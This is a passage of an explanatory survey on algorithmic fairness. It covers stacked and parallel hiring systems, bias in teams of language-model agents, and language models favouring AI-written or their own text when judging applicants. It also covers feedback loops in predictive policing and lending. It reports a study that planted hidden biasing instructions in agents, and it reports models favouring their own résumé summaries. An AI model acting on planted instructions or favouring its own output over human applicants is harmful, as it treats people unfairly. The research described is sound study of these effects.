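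Their remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, has the platform pick an advertiser at random before considering who the visitor is. Only that advertiser then decides whether to show its ad. If each advertiser is picked half the time, both the parent and the colleague see the job ad 25% of the time. Neither advertiser has to change its system or coordinate with the other. But across these two visitors, the space stays empty half the time instead of a quarter, so a platform that earns money from each ad has a reason to reject this remedy.

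If the recruiter tries to fix the problem alone by watching group averages, it can end up hiding the problem. Suppose the job ad reaches 60% of qualified men, 60% of qualified women without young children, and 20% of qualified new mothers, who make up half of the qualified women. The average for women is 40%, so the recruiter bids more for women. The seller still outbids it for the mothers, so the extra ads go to the other women. When the ad reaches all of those other women, the average for women is 60%, the same as for men, but the ad still reaches only 20% of the mothers. Dwork and Ilvento point out that the law may bar an employer from collecting data on who is a parent, which would prevent the employer from detecting this gap.

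### Stages in series

An employer may use several systems in a row, such as a résumé filter, an online test and software that scores a recorded interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and each stage passes 60% of the men and 51% of the women who reach it. The women's rate is 85% of the men's, so each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule.

| | Men left | Women left | Ratio at this stage | Ratio so far |
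|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Passed the résumé filter | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Passed the online test | 360 | 260 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Passed the scored interview | 216 | 133 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

At 0.61, the process as a whole is far below the threshold of 0.8, and two stages would have been enough to put it below. Under the federal guidelines that contain the rule, employers should also check the total selection process for a job. An employer that did so would find the problem, but three vendors who each tested only their own product would miss it.

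The ratios multiply exactly if each stage's rates are calculated only from the people who reached that stage. If the vendors tested their products on all applicants, the final ratio would depend on how much the rejections overlap. If all three products rejected the same people, 600 men and 510 women would pass every stage, and the final ratio would still be 0.85. Overlap can leave a person with no offers when separate employers decide, but it limits the harm when one employer uses the systems in sequence, because the later stages reject nobody new.

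Stages can also conflict because they serve different purposes. Dwork and Ilvento describe a university that admits ten equally qualified students. Two can pay for themselves, five need a quarter of the tuition covered, and three need all of it covered. The aid office has limited funds and gives each student the same chance of a full package. Admissions and aid each treat the ten alike, but the two who can pay are able to attend without aid, and the other eight can attend only if they win the aid lottery. To call this unfair, someone has to decide that academic merit, not wealth, should determine who attends.

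### Decisions in parallel

If the same three systems belonged to three employers, and an applicant needed only one acceptance, the disparity could look much smaller. With independent decisions, 93.6% of men and 88.2% of women would receive at least one, a ratio of 0.94. But 6.4% of men and 11.8% of women would be rejected by all three employers. Women would then be 1.8 times as likely as men to be rejected everywhere, compared with 1.2 times as likely to be rejected by any given employer. Whether parallel decisions shrink or magnify a disparity therefore depends on whether the auditor compares acceptances or rejections.

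Dwork and Ilvento compare differences in probability. In their example, two colleges each admit one student with a probability of 0.50 and another with a probability of 0.01. Each college is fair if the distance between the students is 0.49. But the first student's chance of getting into at least one college is 0.75 and the second's is about 0.02, so the difference grows to 0.73. The difference eventually shrinks as the students apply to more colleges, because both become almost certain to get into at least one. For students with chances of 0.5 and 0.1 at each college, the difference exceeds the original 0.4 when both apply to between two and eight colleges.

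This is less troubling than the job ad, because the second college improves both students' chances and doesn't treat equally qualified people differently. It counts as unfair only if the colleges together must meet the same limit as each college alone. The unfairness is clearer when equally good students apply to different numbers of colleges. If each college independently admits either student half the time, a student who can afford one application fee has a 50% chance of getting in somewhere, while one who can afford three has an 87.5% chance.

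Dwork and Ilvento also found a condition under which adding a college keeps the system fair. The existing colleges, taken together, must be fair and give every student at least a 50% chance of getting into one or more of them. The new college must also be fair and give every student at least a 50% chance of admission. If one student has a 50% chance at each of two such colleges and another has a 90% chance at each, their chances of getting into at least one are 75% and 99%, so the difference shrinks. Several selective colleges can meet the condition as a group even if none does alone. Few employers could meet it, since popular jobs draw far more applicants than there are openings.

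The order in which candidates are considered can also cause unfairness. A company that interviews people one by one until it has filled its posts may judge each person fairly but never reach those at the end of the list. People with friends at the company tend to hear of jobs first, so they may be interviewed earlier. In a method called PermuteThenClassify, the company shuffles the whole list before it begins, and takes the last few people if it would otherwise run out of candidates before filling its posts. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method can guarantee fairness if someone chooses the order of arrival to cause unfairness and the company doesn't know how many candidates will come.

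The unfairness of separate systems can also cancel out. Suppose one college admits Ann with a probability of 0.8 and the equally qualified Ben with a probability of 0.2, and another college does the reverse. Each student has an 84% chance of getting into at least one. An auditor would find a serious violation at either college, even though the students have the same overall chance of a place. The colleges would have to coordinate to achieve this on purpose, and the balance would disappear if one of them closed or if everyone preferred the same one.

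### Bias in teams of language models

In these examples, a fixed rule combines the decisions, but agents built on language models can also read one another's arguments and change their answers. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested how this affects differences between men and women. They used ten models from five companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and put three different models in each team. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 Americans earned more than $50,000, and eight teams predicted whether each of 763 German bank customers was a high credit risk.

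The agents discussed each case for up to five rounds, stopping when all three agreed, which they almost always did. In the "memory" format, each agent read the others' answers and refined them. In "collective refinement", each agent drafted an answer alone before reading the others' drafts. Madigan and colleagues measured bias in six ways, one of which is the gap between the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women. Three of the income teams had these accuracy gaps:

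| Team | Members' gaps when working alone | Memory | Collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first team was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any of its own. Across all comparisons of a team with one of its members, the median change in the accuracy gap was a 3% fall on the income data and an 8% fall on the credit data. In the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income data and 45% on the credit data. Madigan and colleagues conclude that a team's behavior can't be predicted from its members' behavior.

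They also report that some teams amplified bias by up to a factor of ten, but this seems to depend on which member the team is compared with. The third team's gap in precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) was 0.256 in the memory format. That is 11 times Grok 4's gap of 0.023, but slightly below Claude Sonnet 4's gap of 0.277.

The smaller changes could be noise, and Madigan and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If about a third of the 488 people were women, as in the full dataset, different answers about four women would move the accuracy gap by about 2.5 points, roughly the whole increase in the first team. The models working alone were also told not to give reasons, while those in teams had to give them, so some of the change may come from writing out reasons rather than from discussion.

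### What a vote would have predicted

A team of models can be much more or less biased than its members, even if they never communicate. Suppose three models each misjudge 20% of women and 10% of men, a gap of 10 points, and the team decides by majority vote. If the models misjudge the same women but err independently on men, the vote is wrong for 20% of women and 2.8% of men, and the gap grows to about 17 points. If they misjudge the same men but err independently on women, the vote is wrong for 10.4% of women and 10% of men, and the gap shrinks to 0.4 points. The members' bias scores are identical in both cases, so a researcher predicting the team's bias would also need to know which people each model misjudged, which a failure matrix records.

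Research on accuracy already uses this kind of comparison. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) treats a majority vote over independent answers as the baseline for judging what debate adds. *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows that a team's vote becomes almost certain to choose the right answer as the team grows, even if each member only slightly favors it. Voting magnifies a small prejudice in the same way. If a model prefers one of two equal candidates 55% of the time, a majority of 101 independent answers will prefer that candidate about 84% of the time.

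Researchers disagree about whether discussion adds anything to a vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theories. One gives conditions under which debate beats a vote, and in the other, debate among identical agents that all hear one another doesn't improve accuracy on average. In the logic problems of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time, while those facing a wrong majority did worse. The agents' first answers therefore predict much of the outcome but not all of it, because in one setting agents that heard a strong model's reasoning corrected their mistakes less often (80%) than those that heard a weaker model's (93%).

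Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, found that preferences become more lopsided when agents work in a chain. In each of 70 scenarios, four copies of a model took turns dividing 100% of their preference among three candidates of different age, sex and race, and each copy read the reasoning of those before it. The effect appeared in all eight models tested, and giving the agents different roles didn't stop it. But the measure counts any uneven split as bias. A team that strongly preferred a woman in one scenario and a man in the next would score as highly biased both times, even if it favored neither sex overall. Li and colleagues do report overall preferences for younger, female and Black candidates.

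### Planting a bias in one agent or in all of them

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, had more control over the source of the bias, because they planted it. Their agents predicted which students would fail a course, using records of 395 mathematics students and 649 students of Portuguese. Some agents had hidden instructions to favor one sex in borderline cases. The effect of the instructions is

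FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_d − b_d),

where *b* is a group's predicted failure rate without the instructions, *r* is its rate with them, *f* is the favored group and *d* the other one. If an instruction to favor women lowers their predicted failure rate from 30% to 20% and raises men's from 30% to 35%, FBS is 0.15.

The largest team had a language model that predicted the result, another that explained patterns in the data, and a third that acted as judge. It also had a conventional statistical predictor. If the two predictors agreed, their answer stood, and if they disagreed, the judge decided. The results for instructions to favor women in mathematics were:

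| Model | One biased predictor working alone | Team, biasing one agent at a time (sum of three effects) | Team, all three agents biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.194 | 0.143 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that teams amplify bias beyond the sum of the separate effects. The results clearly show this only for Gemini 3, since the excess for GPT-5.4 is within the reported margins of error. For the other three models, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. For every model except GPT-5.4, the fully biased team was less biased than one biased predictor working alone, so the team's design suppressed part of the bias.

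Wu and colleagues' explanation for the Gemini result follows from the design. If only the predictor is biased, a neutral judge can overrule it. If only the judge is biased, it decides few cases because the predictor and the statistical model usually agree. When both are biased, the predictor disagrees with the statistical model more often, and a biased judge decides each disagreement. Someone who knew the design could have predicted that the combined effect would exceed the sum of the separate effects, but probably not how large the result would be for each model.

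### Negotiating who gets treatment

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, argue that negotiation can produce fairness that neither agent would reach alone. They ran 600 debates with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. In each debate, two agents divided scarce hospital resources among eight patients over three rounds. One agent drew on a philosophical text, such as John Rawls's argument for giving priority to the worst-off. The other had either no ethical guidance or instructions to favor patients who were white, young, male or rich.

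One measure was the share of needs met for the worst-off patient. On this measure, the final plans of the agent following Rawls averaged 0.668 with an unguided partner and 0.593 with the prejudiced partner, whose own plans averaged 0.061. These scores are for each agent's separate final plan, not a joint one, and Chaki and colleagues report no scores for agents working alone. The averages therefore can't show that negotiation achieved what neither agent could alone. In the one debate they print in full, the worst-off patient's score fell from 0.50 in the guided agent's first plan to 0.25 at the end, and both final plans used more medicine than the hospital had.

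The debates do suggest that an agent's partner affects its results. The prejudiced agent had the same instructions throughout, but its score for the worst-off patient ranged from 0.061 when its partner followed Rawls to 0.503 when its partner gave extra weight to disadvantaged patients. A test of that agent alone would give only one figure and could not predict both results.

Together, the experiments show that averaging the members' bias scores is a poor way to predict a team's bias. The team's bias might still be predictable from the members' answers for each person and the rule for combining them, but none of the experiments tested this. Madigan and colleagues could do so with data they already have by taking a majority vote of the three models' solo answers for each person and comparing the vote's gap with the team's. If the gaps matched, the supposedly emergent bias would mostly be explained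 by which errors the members share. Any difference would be evidence of what discussion adds, provided the solo models had also had to give reasons.

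## Do language models favor AI-written content over human-written content?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models usually preferred items with AI-written descriptions, and did so more strongly than human judges did. They call this tendency AI–AI bias. When shoppers or employers ask a model to recommend a product or shortlist applicants, it may have to choose between human-written and AI-written text. If most models share this bias, people who write without AI could lose out in these choices.

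### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote their own versions from a list of the product's features, the rest of the paper, or the film's title and year.

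The same five models then each read a human-written and an AI-written description of one item, without being told which was which, and picked one to recommend. Each model saw every pair twice, in opposite orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice for texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| AI writer | Item | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Gap (points) |
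|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The models' figures are averages, but all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reconstructed the results from the public data and found that each model chose those descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time.

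A model that chooses the AI text more than half the time isn't necessarily biased, because the AI may have written the better description. Laurito and colleagues reason that a real difference in quality should sway people too, so they count only the gap between models and people as bias. The models chose GPT-3.5's film summaries 56% of the time but showed no bias by this measure. For products, the models and the people preferred opposite versions.

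Laurito and colleagues describe the human test as preliminary. Six other people might have closed a gap of 11 or 12 points, but probably not a gap of 53. The comparison also assumes that the judges would notice any real difference in quality.

Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first. GPT-4 did so 73% of the time when it compared its own film summaries with human ones. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favoring either writer, but the bias still pulls the result toward 50%. A model that picks the first text in 80% of comparisons regardless of who wrote it, and picks the AI text in 90% of the rest, would choose the AI text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9). In the runs that recorded position, Żatuchin found that order typically decided about 40% of the items, so the models' preference for AI text may be stronger than the figures in the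 table.

### Recognition, a halo effect or better writing?

Laurito and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a model treats the style of an advertisement as evidence that the product is good. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the human texts may have been less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them. Yu also doubted that the results show discrimination by identity, since the models may simply prefer certain regularities of style. If developers train models to communicate effectively, the preference might reflect efficiency rather than prejudice.

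In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They accepted that the models may be reacting to style rather than identity, but argued that the harm to people is the same. They also questioned what "effective" could mean if human readers aren't the standard. A text that persuades only models is effective at communicating with models, which is the risk they set out to study.

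The reply is convincing about amateurs, at least for products and papers, but the claim that the AI texts were no better still depends on the judgments of a few research assistants. Both texts in a pair also described the same item, so a model that chose by style couldn't end up with a worse product. The experiments therefore don't show how much better a product with a human-written description would have to be for a model to choose it.

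Another possible explanation is that each model recognizes and favors its own writing. Żatuchin tested this with the formula

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is how often model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human one, and μ is the overall average. The term aᵢ is the general appeal of model *i*'s text, bⱼ is model *j*'s general tendency to choose AI text, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for its own text. Across the three types of item, γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of five points. These models seem to share a preference for AI text, and any extra preference for their own was small. Żatuchin declares an interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

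The models might also have recognized AI writing in general. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written various texts. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the prose 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. Deliberate recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the results from 2024 models, but newer models may be able to act on such recognition.

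A model could also favor familiar writing without identifying its source. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports a related effect in search software. One program strongly favored human-written passages after training on human text, but favored AI-written passages after training on an AI-written version of the same collection. If training data shapes preferences this way, the preference for AI-written text could grow as more of it enters training data.

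### Self-preference in hiring

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had several models write a new one from the rest. A model then saw only its own summary and the original, and chose the stronger. The researchers asked for summaries of similar length because models may favor longer text.

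They define self-preference as the probability that a model selects a summary it wrote, minus the probability that it selects the alternative. A bias of 82% means that the model picks its own summary 91% of the time and the human-written one 9%.

To control for quality, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that compares the two summaries in each pair while adjusting for features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the coefficient for being the model's own work, the adjusted bias is

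e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β).

Self-preference ranged from 67% to 82% for the five larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It was 28% for Mistral-7B and about 12% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The smallest Llama model showed no significant preference for its own work.

Measures of tone and grammar miss some of what makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The three models in this test consistently chose their own summaries even where the people preferred the human version. Most models also still preferred their own work when they had only polished the applicant's summary rather than written a new one.

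These results may not all reflect self-preference. Every comparison with a human summary used the model's own summary, so a general preference for AI text would produce the same result. The models' preference for their own summaries was much weaker when the alternative came from another model. After the quality adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over those of two other models by 12% and 15.5%, Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

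Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten résumés, a human-written and an AI-written one for each of five people. An unbiased model would choose two of each kind on average. Candidates who used the evaluator's own model were between 23% and 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ more in qualifications than two versions of the same résumé do, so style would probably matter less in a real pool.

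The researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction to focus on the résumé's quality and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. The other was a majority vote among the main model and two small models that had shown little bias.

| Adjusted bias toward own summaries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore authorship | 61% | 30% | 60% |
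| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues designed both remedies to weaken self-recognition, but their success doesn't prove that self-recognition caused the bias. The instruction may have worked by directing attention to quality. The two small models can outvote the larger one whatever the reason for its bias. An employer would need to check that they don't also make the shortlist worse.

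### When researchers change only the label

Models tend to favor human writing when they are told who wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in many styles, and paired each with a version GPT-4 wrote in the same style. They asked 556 people and 13 language models which passage in each pair better matched the style.

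| Labels on the passages | People choosing the AI passage | Models choosing the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels made people choose the AI passage 13.7 percentage points more often, and models 34.3 points more often. Queneau's fame doesn't explain this, because the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect. In a second experiment, with passages by 14 models, the shift was 25.8 points.

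One exercise was to tell the story without using the letter *e*. GPT-4's version contained nine *e*'s, and the human version contained none. The models chose GPT-4's version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. Human judges were less likely to choose it when it was labeled as human-written.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that models scored texts under human names higher than texts under AI models' names. The effect of particular AI names depended on which model was scoring. Claude tended to favor texts under rival models' names, while Gemini tended to mark them down.

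These findings are compatible with AI–AI bias, because Laurito and colleagues did not label the texts by source. A model may favor AI style in unlabeled text, yet rate the same text lower once it is labeled as AI-written. A rule that required applicants to disclose their use of AI could therefore reverse the advantage instead of removing it. Without labels, the models also showed no overall preference between Queneau's passages and GPT-4's, which suggests that the preference for AI style depends on the kind of writing.

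Models' trust in human experts and algorithms has been similarly inconsistent. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, first tested eight models in 2024. When asked to rate their trust from 1 to 100, all eight rated human experts higher than algorithms on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models then saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert was the better predictor as often as the algorithm was. The models still bet on the algorithm more often, and did so in about 70% of cases when the task was to predict students' performance.

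In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average trust ratings were close to neutral, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than before. They were also better at betting on the stronger predictor, and only a weak preference for algorithms remained. Results from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how current models weigh human and machine advice.

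### Does the bias persist in newer models?

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of newer models in hiring. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators read only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also read the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12 points. The models in Xu and colleagues' main experiment read only the summaries, so that experiment may overstate how much style matters when a model reads a full application.

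Some evaluators also favored their own letters. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially no extra points. The evaluators most strongly rewarded letters that closely matched the job advertisement, and measurable features of the text explained almost as much of the variation in scores as the writer's identity did. This makes it less likely that evaluators favored letters because they recognized their own writing. The favored letters may still have been better written, since an employer may have good reason to prefer a letter that addresses the job.

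Pagan and colleagues also measured whether a letter could outweigh a better CV. They gave the stronger half of the candidates letters written by one model and the weaker half letters written by another. In the worst combination, the difference between the two models' letters pushed about 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the roughly two who fell out even when the same model wrote every letter.

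All the letters came from AI, so the study can't show whether newer models prefer AI text to human text. Research on schoolwork and academic papers has mixed results. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that AI markers gave AI-written essays lower scores than human-written ones, while human markers gave both almost the same average score. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones. When people compared 15 pairs with especially large score differences, they judged the human paper better 56.7% of the time and the AI paper better 33.3%. Choosing those pairs probably exaggerates the disagreement between AI reviewers and people.

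*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine learning conferences. At one conference, reviewers who seemed to have used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The extra increase for AI-assisted papers disappeared once the researchers controlled for paper quality, which suggests it wasn't a bias toward AI-written content. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

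The evidence doesn't settle whether AI–AI bias persists. None of these newer studies repeats Laurito and colleagues' comparison of human and AI descriptions, and the results suggest that the direction of any preference depends on the task.

### Who bears the cost?

If each model favored only its own text, an applicant who used ChatGPT might do well with some employers and badly with others. But if all models favor AI text in general, someone who writes without AI is at a disadvantage everywhere, even if every employer uses a different model. To measure how often this happens, one could arrange the data from Laurito and colleagues' experiments in a failure matrix, with a row for each human-written description and a column for each model, and count the descriptions that lost to the AI version with all five models.

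Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for a leading AI model just to get fair consideration, a cost they call a "gate tax". People who can't pay would lose opportunities, and those who do would be paying only because the evaluator is biased. If the number of places is fixed and everyone pays, nobody gains an advantage.

The disadvantaged applicants in Pagan and colleagues' study used AI, but their letters came from small models that run on a personal computer. Their disadvantage may therefore come from lacking access to better tools rather than from not using AI. Pagan and colleagues note that employment law doesn't protect people according to which writing tool they can afford. Employers also usually can't see which tool an applicant used, so ordinary checks on race or sex would not reveal the problem.

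Human readers can instead discourage AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that admissions staff gave markedly lower ratings to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. An applicant who doesn't know whether a person or a model will read their essay can't tell whether using AI will help.

Laurito and colleagues describe a more speculative scenario in which AI agents trade on their own account and gradually come to deal mainly with one another because they prefer offers written in an AI style. Their experiments don't test this, since the models made one-off choices between descriptions rather than dealing repeatedly with sellers. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) comes somewhat closer by varying the attitude toward AI in otherwise matching résumés. Most models ranked the version that was skeptical of AI below the others, although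 it expressed its doubts constructively. But a reaction to a candidate's opinions doesn't show that agents prefer other agents as partners. The label experiments suggest that agents might prefer human partners if AI sellers had to identify themselves. A direct test would let agents trade repeatedly with people and other agents at the same prices, and vary the style of the offers separately from the stated identity of the seller.

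Human prose can carry signs of a writer's class, race or nationality that AI prose usually lacks, and the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiments may have been responding to those signs rather than to human writing as such. If so, the bias would fall mainly on groups that already face discrimination, who may also be the least able to pay for the best models.

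## What happens when models learn from data that models have shaped?

Fairness researchers have studied feedback loops like Manheim's policing example in more detail. An early case was predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur and police send patrols there. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what would happen if police in Oakland, California, looked for drug crime using the algorithm from PredPol, then one of the largest US vendors of such software.

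"To Predict and Serve?" estimates drug crime in Oakland without police data by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in some mostly non-white, low-income neighborhoods as elsewhere. Using those records, PredPol's predictive policing algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

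This result shows inherited bias but no feedback loop, because the algorithm's choices did not affect its data. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city then widened.

In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, a company representative said that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replied that for any type of crime, even representative records would become unrepresentative if police found more crime in the targeted areas. But the 20% increase in crime found in those areas was an assumption, and the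 size of the real effect could be quite different.

### Why patrols concentrate in one district

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the feedback loop with an urn of colored balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day, the police department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. The mix of balls therefore represents past recorded crime and also sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

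Even if the two districts have the same crime rate, the urn model doesn't reliably settle on an even split of patrols. When it starts with one ball of each color, every long-run split is equally likely, so early luck decides the outcome. When it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the split will probably stay near 60 to 40, and a bias in the old records will persist.

If one rate is even slightly higher, Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B has 52.4% of the crime, but its share of new records also depends on how often police go there:

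| Share of patrols sent to B | B's share of new crime records |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

In every row, B's share of the new records is larger than its share of the patrols, so adding those records to the data sends even more patrols to B. This continues until B has all the patrols.

The theorem gives no time scale for this. With rates this close, based on the urn's average growth, the records would have to grow billions of times over before B got 90% of the patrols. In a real city, the division of patrols would mostly reflect early luck. Concentration is faster when the rates differ more or old records fade. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, one with about 31% more estimated drug use than the other, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 days, all patrols ended up going to the district with more drug use,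 which had only 56.7% of the crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer visits. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in the paper implies that the busier district would get about 60% of patrols, not far above its share of crime. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably and that policing doesn't affect how much they report.

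The remedy is to correct for how often police watch each district. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime rates, but 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B. A will produce nine times as many records as B. Ensign and colleagues would keep each record from A with a probability of 10% and each record from B with a probability of 90%. The two districts then add records at equal rates, proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 for B. If B had 10% more crime than A, it would add 10% more kept records than A. A department could also keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

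When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data this way in simulations of PredPol, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct ratio. The filter requires no change to the software, but it corrects only for the number of visits. If officers search harder or record more minor offenses in one district, the filtered records will still exaggerate crime there.

### Stable models and optimal models

Predictions can also change the outcome itself, not just which outcomes people record. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result when someone deploys it. Retraining means choosing the next model to fit the data that the current one produced:

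θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected error on D(θₜ).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have lower error, with each measured on the data it would itself produce. Stable and optimal models can differ, as a lending version of the paper's main example shows.

Suppose that, at a uniform interest rate, 70% of a bank's riskier borrowers and 30% of its safer ones would default. The bank charges more to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. If it predicts default rates of 50% plus θ percentage points for the riskier group and 50% minus θ for the safer group, the real rates are 50% plus or minus (20 + 0.2θ) percentage points. The first model predicts 70% for the riskier group, but the real rate becomes 74%. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and it eventually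 settles at 75%, where it matches the real rate. An accuracy audit would then find no error, even though the feedback between predictions and defaults has widened the gap between the groups from 40 to 50 percentage points.

The optimal model predicts a default rate of about 83% for the riskier group, but about 77% of them default. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's because its predictions shift borrowers toward outcomes that are easier to predict. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's prediction error, not to what is best for borrowers.

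Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best-fitting model, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is not below 1, retraining may never settle. For example, if an outcome happens only when the model predicts that it won't, the predictions will alternate forever.

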